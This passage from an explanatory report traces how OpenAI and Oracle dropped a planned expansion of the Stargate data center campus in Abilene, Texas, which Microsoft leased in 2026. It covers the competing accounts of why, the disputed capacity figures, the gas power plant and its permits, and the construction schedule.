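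Oracle's presence on that list does not mean it got Abilene this way. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg named locations including Phoenix, Chicago and North Dakota, but none in Texas.

Demand for data centers did not fall when Microsoft stepped back. According to CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth* (2025), large cloud companies leased a record 7.4 GW in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024, and Oracle leased 5.4 GW of that, much of it for Stargate.

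### The CoreWeave option

In one case, Microsoft seems to have declined computing capacity that OpenAI then agreed to buy. CoreWeave (2025) announced on March 10, 2025, that OpenAI would buy up to $11.9 billion of computing from it and receive $350 million of its stock. Ten days later, Semafor reported that Microsoft had chosen not to exercise an option to buy nearly $12 billion of extra capacity from CoreWeave, and that OpenAI had taken the contract instead.

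OpenAI's purchase from CoreWeave is certain, but the claim that Microsoft turned down its option comes from Semafor's unnamed sources, and both Microsoft and CoreWeave declined to comment. The claim is plausible because the option and OpenAI's contract were for nearly identical amounts. It is also compatible with CoreWeave's description of OpenAI's deal as a "net new contract", since an unused option does not commit anyone to buy.

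That month, CoreWeave denied an earlier Financial Times report that Microsoft was leaving some of its existing CoreWeave agreements over missed deadlines. CoreWeave said there had been "no contract cancellations or walking away from commitments", according to Reuters' *AI firm CoreWeave denies contract cancellations with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft could have declined the option without canceling anything, so CoreWeave's denial and Semafor's report can both be true. According to Techzine, the Financial Times also said that the dispute was not part of a wider change in Microsoft's data center plans.

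Microsoft remained a very large customer of CoreWeave. It had provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and had agreed to spend more than $10 billion with the company by 2030, according to Capital Brief's *Microsoft withdraws some CoreWeave agreements ahead of US$35b IPO*. OpenAI kept buying, and its contracts with CoreWeave had reached about $22.4 billion by September 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025).

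This is the closest documented case of Microsoft declining capacity and OpenAI taking it, though it did not involve Abilene.

### Microsoft's return to leasing

By November 2025, Microsoft was looking for capacity almost everywhere. Ontiveros and colleagues found that it was building, leasing and considering remote sites it would once have avoided. It was also renting chips from smaller cloud companies, including IREN, Nebius and Lambda. SemiAnalysis called this Microsoft's worst option, because it had to pay another company's profit margin on computing it could have supplied itself.

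Dylan Patel asked Nadella how this fitted with the pause. Nadella answered that Microsoft could now see where the demand was, and would lease buildings or rent chips wherever it lacked capacity. This came close to admitting that Microsoft had misjudged demand a year earlier. His concern about being stuck with one generation of chips may still have been sound, but Microsoft had ended up short of computing capacity and was paying others to provide it.

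The change soon showed in Microsoft's accounts, which at the end of June 2026 listed $329.1 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to BTW Media. Most were for data centers. The payments run for as long as 20 years, and some of the leases still depend on conditions in the contracts. During that year, Microsoft also took over the Abilene expansion that OpenAI had declined (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

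## How Microsoft came to lease the expansion in 2026

In the fall of 2025, while Microsoft was returning to the leasing market, Oracle and OpenAI were planning an expansion next to the eight buildings at Abilene. Within six months, they had given up the expansion and Microsoft had leased it.

### The plan to expand

The expansion began as a small part of a contract between OpenAI and Oracle. In July 2025, the companies agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data center capacity in addition to Abilene, which would bring the total under development to more than 5 GW, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). OpenAI (2025) later valued the agreement at more than $300 billion.

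The 600 MW that the two companies proposed for Abilene in September seems to have counted toward the 4.5 GW that OpenAI had agreed to rent, making up about 13 percent of it. In its fact sheet, Oracle (2025) wrote that three new sites, the existing campus and the expansion could together deliver over 5.5 GW. Subtracting the existing campus's 1.2 GW leaves about 4.3 GW, close to the amount in the contract. The expansion would have brought Abilene to 1.8 GW, which news reports usually rounded up to 2 GW.

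Both companies called the expansion "potential", but Crusoe began preparing for it before a lease was signed. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to early November 2025. In December the developers registered Buildings 9 and 10 with the state. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 9 lists it at 738,382 square feet, with an estimated cost of $6.3 billion and work to begin in February 2026. Crusoe had already cleared land and made detailed plans when Oracle and OpenAI withdrew, which left it without a tenant for the expansion.

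### March 2026

Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported on Friday, March 6, that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion, that Meta was considering the site instead, and that Nvidia had helped arrange Meta's talks with Crusoe.

Nvidia had an interest in who leased the expansion, because the tenant would choose the chips. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and had then approached Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Nvidia wanted to keep chips made by its competitor AMD out of a campus that already used Nvidia's.

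Oracle replied on X on Monday, March 9, calling the coverage "false and incorrect". Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then clarified that the companies had dropped only the lease on the expansion and that the 4.5 GW agreement was still on track. The same day, a screenshot of a fake LinkedIn post, in which a supposed insider confirmed Bloomberg's story, spread online.

Within a week of the first report, The Information reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to lease "hundreds of megawatts" at the site and that Meta was still negotiating. It cited two unnamed sources, one with direct knowledge of the discussions. On March 24, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent the site, with roughly 700 MW of capacity. When Babu followed up the story for Reuters, Microsoft said it had "nothing to share", Oracle declined to comment and Crusoe did not respond.

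Crusoe announced the deal on March 27, with a statement from Microsoft's Noelle Walsh. A year earlier, Walsh had written that Microsoft was slowing or pausing early-stage projects. Neither company published the rent or the length of the lease.

Whatever happened in the Abilene talks, Meta did sign deals with Crusoe in June 2026 for about 1.6 GW of computing power at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). Neither Microsoft nor Meta has explained why Microsoft got the Abilene site.

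Crusoe quickly found a new tenant after OpenAI withdrew, which suggests that demand for AI computing was not cooling as some investors had feared, at least for a site with land ready and power on the way. But Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, reported in June that Crusoe's Wyoming project had failed to attract several potential customers, including Google.

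### Why Oracle and OpenAI withdrew

Bloomberg attributed the collapse to drawn-out negotiations over financing and to changes in OpenAI's needs. Stocktwits' *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site* describes the second reason as OpenAI's evolving demand forecasts. Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* instead cites OpenAI's reluctance to provide forecasts at all, a reason Bloomberg's opening summary does not give.

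A few days later, The Information reported that OpenAI had declined the extra capacity several weeks before Bloomberg's story. According to one person involved in the talks, Oracle still planned to expand for a different AI customer and gave up only around the start of March.

The two versions are largely compatible. OpenAI's changed needs would explain why it declined, and Oracle could then have found financing harder to get because it would have been taking on a large lease without its planned customer. Tom's Hardware noted that Oracle reportedly already had more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it brought in. But neither outlet reported that losing OpenAI caused the financing trouble, and the two problems may have been separate.

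Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". According to O'Brien, Katti also said that OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development across the United States, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin. Oracle said on March 9 that it had finished leasing the whole 4.5 GW. If that is right, OpenAI moved part of its order without reducing the total.

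The most detailed explanation of why OpenAI preferred other sites concerns the timing of Nvidia's chip releases. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported that the expansion would not have power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips in the first buildings. Tom's Hardware concluded that OpenAI would have been paying for 600 MW of outdated Blackwell hardware.

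That conclusion doesn't follow, because a building that opens in 2027 can hold chips bought in 2027. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to fill these same buildings with Rubin chips. Shopifreaks' *Microsoft and Meta Are in Talks to Lease Oracle’s Abandoned Data Center* (2026), a newsletter summary of The Information's reporting, gives a more plausible version, in which OpenAI wanted its Rubin clusters at a different location. If another site could have power sooner, OpenAI would get the new chips running sooner there. In that case, the wait for power would be a bigger problem than the choice of chip.

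Reliability may also have played a part. Winter weather had disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene for several days, taking "several buildings" offline, according to Tom's Hardware. Oracle counted only two buildings as operational at the time, so the outage cannot have affected many working computers. Stocktwits, again citing Bloomberg's story, reported that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. Oracle said publicly that the two companies were working "in lockstep". None of these reports shows that the outage changed OpenAI's mind.

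Oracle's denials dealt mostly with a different claim, and neither post addressed the expansion lease. The second post, on March 10, said that the flagship site was on schedule and that reports of delay to its "planned capacity" were inaccurate. That could be true of the first eight buildings even if Oracle had dropped the next two. The denial has not held up well even for those eight, since Crusoe's completion date had slipped by about half a year. Oracle also had a legal reason to respond forcefully, since shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about data center spending.

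The best-supported explanation, given in both OpenAI's statement and The Information's reporting, is that OpenAI turned down the expansion because it preferred other sites. The accounts of the financing dispute, Oracle's second customer and Nvidia's deposit all come from unnamed sources, though none is implausible.

### Why Microsoft wanted it

Microsoft gave only a general reason for the lease. Walsh's statement said that demand for AI was growing and the company needed "reliable and responsible infrastructure at scale". By then Microsoft was leasing heavily after its pause. Shopifreaks' *Microsoft agrees to rent a 700-megawatt Texas data center* (2026) put Microsoft's new lease commitments at roughly $50 billion in one quarter.

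According to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, Nadella had said on a podcast that he expected the building boom to produce too much computing capacity by 2027 or 2028, and that he looked forward to renting some of it cheaply. Microsoft leased the Abilene expansion anyway, though its buildings should open in 2027. It evidently did not want to rely on cheap capacity being available when it needed it.

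### How large the expansion is

News reports have given at least five different sizes for the expansion. Most of the differences come from mixing IT power with site power.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | OpenAI and Oracle, September 2025 | The early plan; type of power not stated |
| 672 MW | Crusoe and Epoch AI | IT power of both buildings |
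| About 700 MW | Bloomberg, in Babu | Probably the same IT power, rounded |
| 800 MW | PFI | The gap between 1.2 GW and a rounded 2 GW |
| 900 MW | Crusoe | The power plant, and probably the site power |

The 672 MW figure is the most reliable, because it comes from Crusoe's design for the buildings and Epoch AI projects the same total. Bloomberg did not specify which kind of power its 700 MW referred to, but the figure is much closer to 672 than to 900. The 800 MW figure appears in PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), which describes an expansion from 1.2 GW to 2 GW.

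Crusoe gives 900 MW as both the power plant's generating capacity and the size of the site. The figure is reasonable for site power. The first eight buildings have about 1.46 MW of site power per megawatt of IT power, and at that ratio the two new buildings would need about 980 MW. A newer cooling system or less spare capacity could explain the difference.

The difference between the original 600 MW and the later 672 MW is harder to explain. The companies may have rounded down in September 2025, when the project was only a possibility, or Crusoe may have enlarged the design later. The state filings from December, before Microsoft was involved, listed the buildings' floor area but not their power capacity.

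Much of the 2.1 GW planned for all ten buildings will go to cooling and other uses, although O'Brien called it "computing capacity". The buildings' IT power comes to about 1.5 GW, of which Microsoft will have 45 percent.

### The two buildings and their power plant

The new buildings are on the south side of the existing campus. Each has about one and a half times the floor space of an older building but more than three times the IT power, because newer chips draw more electricity per rack. Crusoe plans to cool the buildings with a closed liquid loop, which avoids losing water to evaporation. Epoch AI estimates that the finished project will cost $25.5 billion and provide as much computing as 1.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

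The older campus draws mainly on the grid, but Crusoe is giving the new one a dedicated power plant "behind the meter", meaning it supplies the buildings directly. Batteries will help keep the supply steady. CoStar News' *Microsoft joins tech giant rivals betting on West Texas* reported that the plant would add 900 MW to the grid, but this seems to be a misreading of Crusoe's announcement.

Crusoe did not name the fuel in its announcement, but its permit application suggests it is gas. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* covers additional generating equipment at Abilene for use in data center buildings. The equipment could emit about 760 tons of nitrogen oxides and 870 tons of carbon monoxide a year, even with catalysts to reduce these emissions. Epoch AI lists an air permit application among its sources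 for the two new buildings.

In an investigation published by The Texas Tribune in 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight found that the developers wanted to add 41 gas turbines and 18 diesel generators to the campus, which already had 10 gas turbines. The existing turbines produce 360 MW, so another 41 of the same size would produce almost 1,500 MW, far more than the plant Crusoe announced. The new turbines may be smaller, or the developers may want spares, since a plant that supplies a data center directly has to keep running when some turbines are down for repairs.

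Crusoe may already have many of the turbines it needs. By June 2025 it had ordered 29 from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Only five went into the first plant, which leaves about 800 MW. Cleanview suggested that most of the remaining turbines were for the original campus, but they would suit Microsoft's plant equally well. Crusoe has not said where they will go.

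The permit is a bigger uncertainty. Crusoe built the first plant under minor permits that require no public comment, but the new turbines need a major permit, which requires a full environmental review. The application was still pending when Floodlight published its investigation. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that the developers should have applied for a single permit for the whole project, and that splitting it could violate federal policy. Neighbors also object to the plant. One of them, Omaira Garcia, lives about 500 yards from the existing turbines and learned of the expansion from Floodlight's reporters.

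Kathryn Guerra, a former employee of the state commission who now works for the watchdog group Public Citizen, considers approval "a foregone conclusion". If she is right, the permitting process is more likely to delay the plant than to stop it.

### Schedule and progress

Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. State filings and Epoch AI's page give a more detailed schedule.

| Part of the project | Planned start | Planned completion | Source |
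|---|---|---|---|
| Building 9, shell | February 2026 | April 2027 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Building 10, shell | March 2026 | May 2027 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Campus core building, interior | April 2026 | June 2027 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
| Building 9, interior | Not given | September 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Building 10, interior | May 2026 | November 2027 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |
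| Power plant support buildings | August 2026 | March 2027 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation |

These dates fit Crusoe's target, because a building can receive power months before its computers are running. But they mean Microsoft probably won't have its first 336 MW until the fall of 2027, or the full 672 MW until around the end of that year. Southland Industries, a contractor on the project, expects Abilene's third phase to be complete in December 2027.

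Even that schedule may be optimistic. The developers filed most of these dates in December 2025, when they still expected Oracle and OpenAI to move in. Work on the Building 9 shell was due to start on February 21, but on March 27 Crusoe said only that land clearing and site preparation were under way. The new power plant is also two and a half times as large as the first 360 MW Crusoe built, which took 13 months according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. However, Crusoe has gained experience on the neighboring campus, where at least six of the eight buildings are in use.

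There is little public evidence of progress. When Epoch AI updated its page in July 2026, it listed the expansion as under construction with no computing power yet, but its latest satellite image was from January and showed land clearing. The newest state filing, from June, registers two support buildings for the power plant at an estimated cost of $17 million. This suggests the developers were still moving ahead three months after Microsoft signed, but it doesn't show how much they had built.

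Microsoft has since become more selective about other projects. In November 2026, it was reviewing developments with the smaller cloud companies IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some it considered risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible*. The article did not list Crusoe among these companies.
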